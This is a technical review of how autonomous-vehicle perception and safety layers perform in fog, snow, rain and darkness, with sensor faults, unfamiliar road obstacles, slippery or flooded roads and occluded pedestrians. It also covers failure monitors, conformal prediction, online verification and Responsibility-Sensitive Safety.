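ACDC is a collection of street images taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Researchers mostly use it to test semantic segmentation, in which a network gives every pixel one of 19 labels, such as road, pavement or person. The usual score is mean intersection over union. For each label, the number of pixels to which both the network and the human annotator gave that label is divided by the number to which at least one of them did. The results are then averaged over all the labels. If the annotator marks 90 pixels as pavement, and the network finds 80 of them but wrongly adds ten others, its score for pavement is 80 out of 100, or 80 per cent.

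*Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) reports how one network did after training on clear-weather images only, and after training on all conditions:

| Training images | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather only | 78.6% | 83.5% | 78.7% | 77.0% | 57.8% |
| All conditions | 78.8% | 85.5% | 82.4% | 82.5% | 62.1% |

Fog, rain and snow did little harm to this network's scores, even when it had never trained on them. Each condition was tested on different images, so the scores are only roughly comparable. Some sets may show simpler streets, which could explain why the network scored higher in fog than in clear weather. It clearly did worse at night, and adding night images to the training set closed only about a fifth of the gap to clear weather.

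*LiDSeg* (2026), a newer model, also did worst on ACDC's night images, scoring between 54.9 and 56.0 per cent. The paper's explanation is that a network can learn to undo the effects of fog, rain and snow because they dim or whiten all three colour channels in roughly the same proportion.

An average over 19 classes also hides which mistakes a network makes. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ICM*, point out that wet pavements are easy to confuse with roads, and that many methods fail on snow-covered pavements. Classes such as road and pavement have no distinctive shape, so a network relies on texture, which snow covers. A car that mistakes pavement for road is wrong about where it can drive and where pedestrians are likely to be.

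Li and colleagues trained their network on labelled images taken in clear weather and unlabelled images taken in bad weather. They pasted patches that were easy for the network over patches that were hard for it, within the same class and image, and trained it to give the same answer as before. It scored 75.7 per cent on ACDC, 1.9 points above the previous best. They add that confusion between classes persists even in networks built on DINOv3, a large model pretrained on images from the web.

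Training on unlabelled images can also make a network less accurate. The network learns partly from its own guesses about bad-weather images, so it may reinforce its mistakes. *MC-PanDA++* (2026) reports that a standard version of this training scored 5.5 points below ordinary supervised training on ACDC, though its published margins imply a gain of about 7 points on MUSES, another collection of real bad-weather images. The paper's improved method gained 6.8 points on ACDC and 10.6 on MUSES. Until then, researchers in this branch had tested the step from clear to bad weather only on images with artificial fog.

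### How a failing lidar can make detection worse

Bijelic and colleagues drove 10,000 kilometres through northern Europe in February and December 2019. Their car carried ordinary cameras, lidar, radar and a gated camera, which fires an infrared flash and opens its shutter only when light from a chosen distance returns. They trained detectors on recordings from clear weather and tested them on recordings from all weather. The table gives average precision for cars that are moderately difficult to detect. Dense fog means visibility below 100 metres.

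| Detector | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog | Snow or rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 75.8% | 78.5% | 78.3% | 74.4% |
| Lidar only | 57.3% | 54.8% | 25.2% | 52.3% |
| Radar only | 8.5% | 13.2% | 13.6% | 11.0% |
| AVOD-FPN, camera and lidar | 58.7% | 52.5% | 26.3% | 51.9% |
| All sensors, combined at the end | 78.0% | 78.7% | 68.5% | 75.3% |
| All sensors, combined at the start | 76.6% | 78.2% | 69.2% | 73.7% |
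| All sensors, weighted by entropy | 85.6% | 88.0% | 81.5% | 83.7% |

In dense fog, two detectors that used every sensor scored about ten points lower than one that used only a camera, even though all three had the same camera images. The lidar and camera data had always matched in training, so the networks had learned to rely on that match, which disappeared in fog.

Bijelic and colleagues explain that scenes in bad weather can be simpler, with fewer vehicles and larger gaps between them, so fewer cars are hidden behind others. This accounts for both the camera's steady scores and the radar's rising ones, so the steady scores don't show that fog is harmless to cameras. The radar's scores are still far too low for radar to replace the other sensors, although this radar reported at most 100 targets at a time and gave no height information.

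The most accurate detector also received the entropy of each small patch of sensor data. A patch of uniform grey has low entropy, meaning its values carry little information, so the network can give it less weight. The team also switched off sensors at random during training. Entropy is an imperfect guide, because random speckle from snowflakes has high entropy too. Still, the detector lost only four points in dense fog, although it had not trained on such fog.

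More recent work uses K-Radar, a Korean dataset with camera, lidar and "4D" radar, which also measures height. Weather labels are a poor guide to how much the camera could see, so *RAF* (2026) sorts K-Radar's 58 sequences by what is visible in the images. The view is clear in 21 sequences and partly covered in 28, and the camera shows no objects in the other nine. Lidar and radar may also be impaired in those nine.

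Paek and Kong (2025), in *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space*, divide the area around the car into patches and have the network weight each sensor separately in each patch. They trained the network to detect vehicles with each of the seven possible combinations of the three sensors. It reached an average precision of 73.6 per cent for the position and size of cars, well above earlier methods. That figure combines all weather conditions and covers only cars up to 72 metres ahead in a corridor less than 13 metres wide. It does not measure how well the network detects a pedestrian stepping off the kerb in sleet, which is harder.

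Training on mild weather and testing on severe weather is closer to what a fleet will face, because the worst storms are the rarest in any dataset. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) ran this kind of test on snow data from K-Radar. Its detector, trained in normal weather and light snow, beat an older design, L4DR, by 7.35 points in heavy snow. How a detector learns therefore affects how well it handles weather worse than its training data.

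### Artificial faults

Since recordings of real bad weather are scarce, researchers also deliberately degrade good ones. The same street then appears with and without fog, so a lower score can't come from busier traffic. KITTI-C applies 27 kinds of corruption at five levels, according to *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025). Robo3D covers only lidar and includes weather, outside disturbances and internal faults, according to *OmniLiDAR* (2026).

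MultiCorrupt, by Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues (2024), applies ten kinds of corruption at three levels of severity to the nuScenes recordings. It adds equally thick fog to the camera images and lidar points, so that both sensors deteriorate together. In *SB-BEVFusion*, Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026) used half of these corruptions to test BEVFusion, a widely used detector that combines camera and lidar data in a top-down map. On uncorrupted data, BEVFusion scored 70.3 per cent on a measure that combines finding objects with estimating their position, size, heading and speed accurately.

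| Corruption | Setting, from mild to severe | Mild | Medium | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Visibility of 300, 150 and 50 m | 64.8% | 59.8% | 34.5% |
| Fewer lidar beams | 16, 8 and 4 of 32 left | 63.4% | 48.2% | 30.5% |
| Jitter and motion blur | Increasing noise | 66.9% | 58.7% | 49.9% |
| Misaligned sensors | 1°, 2° and 3°, in 20%, 40% and 60% of the data | 58.4% | 49.4% | 42.4% |
| Frozen frames | 20%, 40% and 60% of frames | 62.8% | 53.9% | 46.8% |

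At the mild level, misalignment did the most harm. An error of one degree shifts the apparent position of an object 50 metres away by about 0.9 metres, and an error of three degrees shifts it by 2.6 metres, close to the width of a lane. The camera then shows a cyclist where the lidar shows empty road. A knock to the sensor mount could cause this even on a clear day, and each sensor would still appear to work perfectly on its own.

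How well a detector copes with corrupted data depends a good deal on how it combines its sensors. Beemelmanns and colleagues tested five leading designs, which kept between 80 and 87 per cent of their normal scores on average over the ten corruptions. The least robust, DeepInteraction, lets camera and lidar data influence each other early, so noise in one soon spreads to the other. It kept only 58 per cent of its score in fog. TransFusion picks its candidate objects from lidar alone, so its score drops most when the lidar has fewer beams. The most robust design, CMT, was trained with sensors missing at random.

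Progress since then has been modest. Essl and colleagues' best new version kept 76.8 per cent of its normal score across the five corruptions they tested, compared with 74.9 per cent for BEVFusion and 76.6 per cent for UniBEV, an earlier design. None of the six detectors they compared scored above 38 per cent in severe fog.

### Driving on with one sensor

A sensor can also fail completely. Essl and colleagues removed the cameras or the lidar and measured average precision over ten kinds of object:

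| Detector | Both sensors | Lidar only | Cameras only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 66.9% | 56.4% | 1.1% |
| UniBEV | 64.2% | 58.2% | 35.0% |
| SB-BEVFusion | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.0% |

Without lidar, BEVFusion detected almost nothing, though its six cameras were working normally. UniBEV's result shows that the images contained enough information for a score of at least 35 per cent. BEVFusion could not use that information because its later layers had always received both kinds of data during training. Essl and colleagues therefore trained their version on a mix of examples, some with both sensors, some with lidar alone and some with cameras alone. This did not reduce its performance when both sensors were available.

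Other designs vary just as widely. *MambaFusion* (2026), which was also trained with missing sensors, kept 85 per cent of its average precision without cameras and 67 per cent without lidar. According to *CrossRay3D* (2025), TransFusion can't run without lidar, and SparseFusion needs both sensors. SparseFusion had the second-best result of the five designs on MultiCorrupt, so a design that copes well with poor data can still fail when a sensor's data is missing.

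*Benchmarking Multi-modal Semantic Segmentation under Sensor Failures* (2025) distinguishes a complete loss of sensor data from intermittent gaps and from noise. A complete loss is the easiest to detect because the car only has to check whether data are arriving. A camera with mud on half its lens passes that check because it still delivers pictures at the normal rate. The recognition model may then list no objects in the blocked half, and the planner receives the same input for that area as it would for an empty street.

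### How well artificial weather predicts real weather

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested whether artificially corrupted images are a good substitute for images of real bad weather. They scored many segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes, a collection of German street scenes in good weather, on both artificially corrupted Cityscapes images and ACDC's images of real bad weather. If the substitute is good, networks that do well on one set should do well on the other, and the correlation between the scores should be close to 1.

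| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 kinds | All of ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Artificial snow is a good guide to real snow, even though it does not look real to a person. Artificial fog is a poor guide to real fog, which is better predicted by artificial frost, a semi-transparent picture of ice laid over the image. The weak result for night is less surprising because the brightness corruption makes images lighter.

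The overall correlation doesn't justify Agnihotri and colleagues' conclusion that researchers no longer need to photograph bad weather. A correlation of 0.76 accounts for about 58 per cent of the differences between networks, and some of it may reflect that better networks do better on everything. It also concerns only how the networks rank. If real fog lowered every network's score by 20 points more than artificial fog did, the correlation would be the same, but an engineer who relied on the artificial test could approve a car for fog that it can't handle.

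The study covers only cameras, and other sensors are harder to simulate. *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says that physical models of lidar in rain and snow often rest on simplifying assumptions, such as how much light the weather absorbs. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) says that weather in CARLA, a popular driving simulator, affects mainly the camera, while lidar and radar stay ideal. Its team added the effects of rain and fog to the lidar data but left the radar data unchanged, because they had no validated model of how radar degrades and field studies report negligible effects. Leaving the radar data unchanged is reasonable for fog, but such a test can't show what happens when ice builds up on the radar's cover.

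The same team's artificial fog is equally thick everywhere, but Bijelic and colleagues found on their drives that extreme weather was local and changed very quickly. A car may go from clear air into a fog bank within a second or two. Abrecht and colleagues favour recording on real roads because the recordings include details nobody thought to specify.

### Objects without a label

Even with perfect sensor data, a car can encounter an object that its recognition model has no class for, such as a mattress in the lane. A standard network computes a raw score for each class in its training and converts the scores into shares that add up to 100 per cent. Only the differences between the scores affect the shares. Suppose a patch of ordinary asphalt gets 12 for "road" and 8 for each of two other classes. The mattress resembles none of these classes and gets −2, −6 and −6 for the same three. The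 conversion gives "road" 96 per cent in both cases.

Anomaly segmentation is meant to avoid this by giving every pixel an extra score for how little it resembles anything familiar. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) compares methods on two sets of photographs of real road obstacles. The Obstacle Track of SegmentMeIfYouCan has 327 test images with 388 obstacles, some at night or in snow. LostAndFound has 1,043 images with 1,709 obstacles, taken in conditions similar to the training data.

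The simplest remedy is to use the raw scores. In the example, the best raw score falls from 12 to −2, which gives the mattress away. On LostAndFound, this raised average precision from 37 to 60 per cent compared with a measure based on the shares. Other methods look for different clues:

| Method | What marks a pixel as unfamiliar | Obstacle Track: pixels | Obstacle Track: objects | LostAndFound: pixels | LostAndFound: objects |
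|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | A low share for the best class | 15.7% | 6.3% | 30.1% | 10.3% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Uncertainty across repeated runs | 4.9% | 1.1% | 36.8% | 13.0% |
| Image resynthesis | A mismatch with a picture generated from the labels | 37.7% | 8.4% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| PixOOD | A poor fit to every known class, judged by pretrained features | 88.9% | 50.8% | 85.1% | 44.4% |
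| RbA | Rejection by every known class | 95.1% | 57.4% | 79.3% | 59.3% |
| LR | Closer resemblance to stand-in objects than to known classes | 92.0% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 72.6% |

The pixel columns give average precision. The object columns combine precision and detection rate for whole obstacles, averaged over different thresholds for how closely the outlines must match. The object scores matter more for safety, because one large box near the car can contain more pixels than 20 distant bricks.

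Monte Carlo dropout, which estimates epistemic uncertainty from repeated runs, did worse than the plain shares on the Obstacle Track. When set to catch 95 per cent of the obstacle pixels, it also flagged half of the ordinary road, so a car can't rely on this kind of uncertainty to detect an object such as a lost mattress.

The best methods rely heavily on large pretrained models. PixOOD uses DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, and LR uses Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects without naming them. Segment Anything outlines an object only where it receives a prompt, so it does not outline an obstacle without one. On LostAndFound, LR scored best on whole objects, but it would have had to flag every road pixel to catch 95 per cent of obstacle pixels, probably because some obstacles were never outlined.

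### Training on stand-ins for the unknown

RbA and LR were also trained on stand-ins, which are objects such as animals or furniture cut out of ordinary photographs and pasted into street scenes. Stand-ins raised RbA's average precision on the Obstacle Track from 87.9 to 95.1 per cent. When RbA was set to catch 95 per cent of obstacle pixels, training on stand-ins also reduced the share of ordinary road pixels it wrongly flagged from 3.3 to 0.08 per cent.

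An object probably no longer counts as unknown once a network has trained on hundreds like it. Shoeb and colleagues warn that networks may overfit to the stand-ins used in training and miss obstacles that are truly new, and that few researchers have studied how the choice of stand-ins affects the results. The Obstacle Track has only 31 obstacles, too few to settle the matter. The extra training also makes networks slightly worse at recognising familiar things, by 1.6 to 2.5 points in the team's experiments.

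Even wrongly flagging 0.08 per cent of road pixels may be too much. If the road fills 500,000 pixels of an image, that is 400 pixels, enough to form a 20-by-20 patch. Nearly every test image contains an obstacle, but almost no image from an ordinary drive does, so most patches flagged in ordinary driving would be false alarms, as with crash alarms.

Several rules make the tests easier than driving. Scoring covers only a region marked in advance as road, whereas a car must first detect where the road is. The benchmark sets the alarm threshold using the correct answers, which no car has. It also discards any detection smaller than 50 pixels. In an image 1,920 pixels wide from a camera with a 40-degree view, a box 30 centimetres wide and high covers about 50 pixels at a distance of about 110 metres, which a car travels in less than four seconds at motorway speed.

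Speed is another obstacle to using these methods in cars. According to Shoeb and colleagues, RbA and similar methods run on a network with about 200 million parameters, too large to run in real time on a car's computer, and image resynthesis has to generate a whole picture for every frame.

Newer work tries to reduce false alarms. In *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation*, He, Tang and colleagues (2026) compare each region with the written names of known classes, so that an odd-looking wall still counts as a wall. They report the best results so far on three benchmarks, SegmentMeIfYouCan, RoadAnomaly and Fishyscapes. Shoeb and colleagues had left the last two out of their comparison because RoadAnomaly has unrealistic camera positions and part of Fishyscapes uses pasted objects, much like the stand-ins. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) follows obstacles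 from frame to frame, on the reasoning that a real one will still be there in the next frame.

A car that detects an unknown object still has little information for predicting how it will move. A deer may jump, while lost cargo stays where it is, and the car should respond differently to each. Shoeb and colleagues found little research on how an unidentified object is likely to behave. A car can track the object's position and speed for a second or so, but those measurements won't show that a motionless deer is about to run.

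### Ice, standing water and hidden lane markings

Some hazards are road conditions rather than objects. The 19 Cityscapes classes include road but not ice or water, so "road" can be the correct label for a surface too slippery for the car to stop on.

A car's braking distance depends on its grip, which engineers describe with the friction coefficient μ, the largest braking force divided by the car's weight. A car travelling at speed v needs at least v²/(2μg) to stop, where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. At 50 kilometres an hour, that is about 12 metres on dry asphalt with a coefficient of 0.8 and about 98 metres on ice with a coefficient of 0.1. On the ice, the car could not stop in time for a cyclist about to swing out 30 metres ahead, even if it forecast the move perfectly.

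Gentle driving reveals little about how much grip a road has. If a car brakes at 2 metres per second squared and the tyres hold, the friction coefficient must be at least 0.2, but it could be 0.25 or 0.8. Finding the true value would require braking or steering near the limit of grip, which careful driving avoids. *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* (2026) describes estimates from on-board sensors as inherently limited for similar reasons. It proposes estimating friction after a drive, using the whole recording, and sharing the results with other cars as a map. The paper reports better accuracy than common methods that work during the drive. The map can give a car advance warning of an icy bend, but only if another car has driven there since the ice formed.

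A camera can detect the road surface ahead, but it can't measure grip. *Heuristic Style Transfer for Real-Time, Efficient Weather Attribute Detection* (2026) reviews systems that class a road as dry, wet or snowy. One of them uses sound recorded on board and reached up to 98 per cent accuracy. If the sound comes from the car's own tyres, it only provides information about the road already under the wheels. The classes are also broad, since "wet" covers both a damp street and one under ten centimetres of water. Clear ice can look just like a wet road.

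The depth of standing water is even harder to measure. Calm water seen at a shallow angle acts as a mirror, so the camera records a reflection of the sky or buildings, and most of a lidar pulse bounces away from the car. The lidar data then show a gap in the road, or show a parked van's reflection as a second van below street level. Radar waves also reflect off the surface, so none of the three sensors measures how far the road is below the water.

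A car could work out the water's depth by subtracting the height of the dry road, stored in its map, from the height of the water's surface. This requires ripples or dirt to return enough lidar points to locate the surface. A surface 30 centimetres above the mapped road would be a good reason to stop. Submerged kerbs and water up to other cars' doors are further clues that a person would use. But the map can't show whether the flood has washed the road away, and the height of the surface doesn't reveal how fast the water is flowing.

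Snow hides lane markings from cameras and lidar. A car with a detailed map can still work out where its lane should be by locating itself from buildings and signs. But human drivers in deep snow tend to follow the ruts left by earlier vehicles, which may run across two mapped lanes. A car that keeps to its mapped lane would be driving where other drivers don't expect it, and a forecasting model based on the mapped lanes would place those drivers in the wrong lanes.

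## Safeguards that do not rely on the likeliest forecast

A car can misjudge what a cyclist will do and still avoid hitting anyone if something other than the most likely forecast limits its speed. A separate monitor can warn that the car is heading into danger, a planner can allow for everything that other road users might legally do, and a fallback can stop the car or call a person for help.

### Learning from drivers who took over

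When engineers test an automated driving system on public roads, a safety driver takes over if the car's behaviour looks dangerous, and the car returns control to the driver if its checks fail. Each of these disengagements marks the preceding seconds as a failure, so test drives produce training data with little extra effort.

A team at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) used such recordings from BMW to train a monitor that needs no access to the driving software. *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* (Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues, 2020) reports an accuracy of more than 85 per cent in predicting failures seven seconds ahead, with false alarms on 20 per cent of safe clips. TUM's press release, *New early warning system for self-driving cars* (2021), gives the accuracy and the seven-second lead time but omits the false-alarm rate.

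Kuhn (2022), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, describes an improved version. He took the ten seconds before each of 2,549 disengagements, from six months of driving around Munich, and an equal number of ten-second clips without one. Three networks each judge three seconds of driving at a time, and the monitor averages their estimates. Guessing would be right half the time:

| Input | Correct verdicts | Computing time |
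|---|---|---|
| Speed, steering, acceleration and turning rate | 78.8% | 3.8 ms |
| Paths the car was planning | 79.6% | 5.9 ms |
| Camera images | 85.1% | 59.5 ms |
| All three | 89.1% | 69.2 ms |

The planned paths are informative because a car in difficulty often produces plans that contradict one another. In one recording, the car planned to move left but stayed on the right, and each new plan had a sharper turn. Finally it planned to stop, and the safety driver took over.

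The seven-second horizon comes from the design of the experiment. In a ten-second clip, the first complete three-second sample ends seven seconds before the disengagement, so the monitor could not have produced a score any earlier. "Accuracy" at that moment seems to mean the detection rate, which Kuhn puts at just over 86 per cent for the improved version, with false alarms on fewer than 15 per cent of safe clips.

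This is much earlier than the alarms from dashcam models, which under a strict count came less than a second before the crash. But the monitor has an easier task, because it can succeed by recognising a difficult place. Seven seconds before the driver takes over, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour is still almost 100 metres from the spot where that will happen. Kuhn and colleagues say that their image network learned to detect generally challenging situations, such as crowded intersections. The test clips also came from the same months of driving around Munich as the training clips, so the network may have learned which of the area's junctions are difficult.

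Disengagements are also an imperfect substitute for crashes. Many happened in situations that would have ended harmlessly anyway. The car's own checks triggered some of them, so the monitor partly predicts what another safety system will do.

A false-alarm rate of 15 per cent would keep the warning on for about nine minutes of every trouble-free hour, which is far too often for a car that stops at each warning. If the car instead slowed by 20 per cent while the warning was on, trips would take about 4 per cent longer. Kuhn suggests this kind of response, with the car switching to a more cautious driving function. Software can make that switch within seven seconds, whereas a person who has stopped watching the road can need up to half a minute to regain control.

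Other monitors learn from disagreement. Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, trained a network to predict where a driving model would depart from what human drivers did. Kuhn reports that another team compared Tesla's Autopilot with a second steering network and predicted disengagements five seconds ahead with 90 per cent accuracy. He tested this method and one other on BMW's recordings, and his own monitor beat the better of them by more than 25 per cent. A high score on one manufacturer's cars may therefore not carry over to another's, and this applies to Kuhn's monitor too.

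A monitor can also judge a single sensor. Kuhn trained two networks, one for the camera and one for the lidar, to predict from the raw data when a detector using only that sensor would do badly. The combined detector then gave that sensor less weight. Average precision across cars, pedestrians and cyclists rose from about 60 to 63 per cent, but it fell for cyclists. Lidar did better overall, so it tended to get more weight, even for small objects that the camera detected better.

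### Failures without a precedent

A monitor trained on past failures can detect a new kind of failure only if it produces familiar symptoms. Suppose an unknown obstacle makes the car brake abruptly and revise its path several times. The speeds and planned paths then resemble those recorded before earlier disengagements, so the monitor may raise an alarm even though it has no record of such an obstacle.

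A car that has labelled a flooded street as ordinary road shows no such symptoms. It keeps its speed, and its plans stay consistent with one another until it is in the water. Kuhn acknowledges that if the system does not detect that it has entered a new environment, its movement data may not reveal the problem until it is too late.

He proposes adding a detector for unfamiliar input. One common type is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The network is trained on familiar scenes, so a poor reconstruction suggests an unfamiliar one. In an experiment by Richter and Roy that Kuhn describes, a small remote-control car used an autoencoder to recognise corridors it had not trained in. It detected every new corridor, slowed down and avoided collisions. After retraining on recordings from those corridors, it could drive faster there.

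The new corridors often looked very different from the old ones, for example because their floors were another colour. On a road, the only unfamiliar thing may be one object in an ordinary street. Kuhn cites a comparison in which no method reliably detected anomalies on common image benchmarks, and a study in which some methods rated unfamiliar images as more typical than the training images. The best obstacle detectors have improved since then, but they still raise too many false alarms.

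*DRARL* (2025) attributes a disengagement to a period of behaviour that the driving policy, the software that chooses the car's actions, has rarely encountered. Its purpose is to improve the policy rather than to warn anyone. This explanation fits a failure on a flooded street better than one at a busy junction that the car has crossed many times and still handles badly.

A monitor that looks inside a driving network may detect and correct a bad forecast without fixing the car's plan. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested whether changing a network's internal forecasts of other vehicles also changed the car's own plan. Sometimes it didn't. One network planned the same position even when the vehicles ahead moved faster and left it room to speed up. In other cases, correcting the forecast for another vehicle shifted the car's own plan in the wrong direction.

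### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a single forecast into a region that contains the true outcome with a chosen probability. Suppose a model has made 99 forecasts of where a cyclist will be in two seconds, using recordings from outside its training set. An engineer takes the 90th smallest of the 99 errors, which is 2.4 metres. For the next cyclist, the software draws a circle of that radius around the forecast position, and the car stays out of it. The circle has at least a 90 per cent chance of containing the cyclist.

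The proof relies on symmetry. If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest past error. In general, with n past errors and a permitted miss rate α, the radius is the kth smallest error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up to a whole number. The guarantee holds however bad the model is, because larger errors produce a larger circle.

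The 90 per cent guarantee is an average over all cases. If 1 per cent of cyclists swerve unexpectedly, the circles could miss every one of them and still reach 90 per cent overall, provided they contain about 91 per cent of the rest. The guarantee also holds only in conditions like those in the recordings, so it lapses on the first snowy day, when forecast errors follow a different distribution. Adaptive versions enlarge the circle after each miss, which helps during an hour of snowfall but comes too late for the first cyclist the circle misses.

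Rarity limits this method too. A miss rate of one in a million requires at least 999,999 recorded errors, because with fewer the formula gives a position past the end of the list.

A related approach guarantees a low error rate by leaving some inputs unclassified. In an image-recognition test that Kuhn describes, the correct label was missing from a network's five best guesses in no more than 2 per cent of cases, with 99.9 per cent confidence. But the network had to reject about 40 per cent of the images to achieve this, and a moving car can't skip that many scenes.

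### Allowing for everything others may lawfully do

Worst-case planning does not use probabilities. It uses a reachable set, which contains every position that a road user could occupy at a given moment. Suppose a cyclist rides at 5 metres a second and can accelerate by at most 2 metres per second squared in any direction. After t seconds, the cyclist must be within t² metres of a point 5t metres ahead. The reachable set is therefore a circle with a radius of 1 metre after one second and 9 metres after three. A swing around a parked van lies inside the set whether a forecasting model gives it a probability of 60 per cent or 3 per cent.

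Real vehicles move in more complicated ways, so exact sets are hard to compute. The Munich researchers told Tech Briefs that they use simplified movement models that are certain to include everything a real road user could do. The resulting sets are larger than necessary, which leaves the autonomous vehicle less space to drive in but doesn't make it less safe.

Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, check a car's plans while it drives. The ordinary planner proposes a path. A safety layer then calculates reachable sets, which cover everywhere other road users could be if they obey the traffic rules. It looks three to six seconds ahead, according to TUM's *The accident preventers* (2020). The layer also searches for an emergency manoeuvre that begins a short way along the path. If the path up to that point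 and the manoeuvre both avoid the reachable sets, the car may drive to that point. Otherwise, it carries out the emergency manoeuvre from the previous check. A car that starts with a verified manoeuvre therefore always has one available.

*Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) requires each manoeuvre to end in a state from which the car can remain safe indefinitely. Without this requirement, a path could be free of collisions for six seconds but leave the car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, five metres behind a stationary lorry.

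This method has a clear advantage over a monitor trained on failures because it doesn't depend on earlier examples of a situation. In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff argue that engineers would have too many situations to verify in advance, even after sorting them into groups. The safety layer instead verifies each path as the planner proposes it.

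In tests on recorded city traffic, Pek and colleagues found that the car executed only safe paths, even when its ordinary planner ignored other road users. Pek also reports more than 100 tests with a BMW 7 Series, involving a static obstacle and simulated vehicles and pedestrians. The tests are good evidence that the planning works but weaker evidence about sensing, because the car does not have to detect a simulated pedestrian through rain or glare.

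Pek and colleagues guarantee what they call legal safety, meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as others follow the rules. Another driver can still hit it. In *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (2014), Althoff and Dolan limited an earlier guarantee to the uncertainties and behaviours in their model. Three kinds of assumption matter most:

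| Assumption | How it can fail | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Others obey the rules | A driver runs a red light | The other car enters a space that the sets left free |
| The car detects everyone who matters | Dirt on a lens hides a cyclist | The cyclist has no reachable set |
| The tyres grip as expected | The car brakes on ice | The emergency manoeuvre needs more room than the software allowed |

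Engineers can weaken these assumptions by allowing for some unlawful behaviour, adding imaginary road users in hidden areas or assuming less grip. Each change enlarges the sets or lengthens the emergency manoeuvre, so the car has less room to drive. Althoff's group still uses this approach in its research car, EDGAR, which carries out only motions that the software has proved safe, according to the Munich machine-learning centre MCML (2025).

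### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, expresses worst-case planning as a set of driving rules with formulas for safe distances. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed it at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology. For two cars in one lane,

minimum gap = vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)² ÷ (2b) − w² ÷ (2B).

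The rear car travels at speed v and the front car at w. The formula assumes that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as B. During its response time τ, the rear car may still be accelerating at a, and then it brakes at b or harder.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres a second, τ is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 metres per second squared, b is 6 and B is 8. The minimum gap is then 22 metres. If worn tyres reduce the rear car's braking to 4, the minimum gap rises to about 40 metres, so a car that wrongly assumes 6 will follow much too closely.

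According to *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), the RSS rules would lead to zero accidents if every car followed them. Human drivers don't, so RSS has the same gap as legal safety. For *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), researchers used theorem-proving software to confirm that cars following RSS don't collide along the lane. They also built checks of whether simulated cars move as the mathematical model assumes, because the proof applies to a real car only as far as that car behaves like the model.

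### A pedestrian hidden behind a van

A forecasting model can't extend a pedestrian's track if the pedestrian has been out of sight until now. Whether the car can stop then depends on its speed:

distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking).

With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the distances are:

| Speed | Dry road, braking at 7 m/s² | Slippery road, braking at 3.5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 7.6 m/s (27 km/h) | 6.4 m | 10.5 m |
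| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 10.1 m | 17.3 m |
| 13.4 m/s (48 km/h) | 17 m | 30 m |

Suppose a child runs out from behind a van ten metres ahead, much as one ran in front of a Waymo car in Santa Monica. On a dry road, a car travelling at 7.6 metres a second stops with more than three metres to spare. At 13.4 metres a second, the car covers four metres before it begins to brake and hits the child at about 35 kilometres an hour. On a slippery road, even the slower car doesn't quite stop in time.

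The same formula gives the highest speed from which a car can stop within a given distance. On a dry road, that speed is about 36 kilometres an hour if a pedestrian could appear ten metres ahead, 24 if the distance is five metres, and 13 if it is two.

### The cost of caution

On a street lined with parked cars, someone could step out two metres in front of a moving car at almost any point. A car driven slowly enough to stop in time would take more than four and a half minutes to cover a kilometre, compared with 72 seconds at 50 kilometres an hour. If someone could step out directly in front of the bumper, no speed above zero would be safe.

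A planner has to exclude some possibilities if the car is to move at a useful speed, and traffic law is one way to choose which. If pedestrians must give way outside crossings, the planner can exclude the possibility that someone steps into the road without looking. But a child may do exactly that, so a car can satisfy legal safety and still hit the child. A developer who wants to protect children must therefore go beyond the legal minimum, for example by making the car slow down near schools. That decision again depends on probabilities, because the developer has to estimate where children are likely to be.

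Pek reports that the car did not drive too conservatively in tests with recorded traffic. This is encouraging, but it depends on assuming lawful behaviour, which keeps the sets small. Recorded drivers also can't react to the car. On a real road, other drivers may move into the gap that a cautious car leaves, and the car then has to drop back to restore the gap.

### Stopping and calling for help

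A car that can no longer drive safely usually stops, but stopping can create a new danger. On a motorway, a driver approaching at 30 metres a second who takes 1.5 seconds to start braking needs about 109 metres to stop on a dry road. If a bend or fog hides the stationary car until the driver is 50 metres away, the driver will hit it unless they can steer around it. A level crossing, a tunnel, rising water and the exit of a fire station are also bad places to stop.

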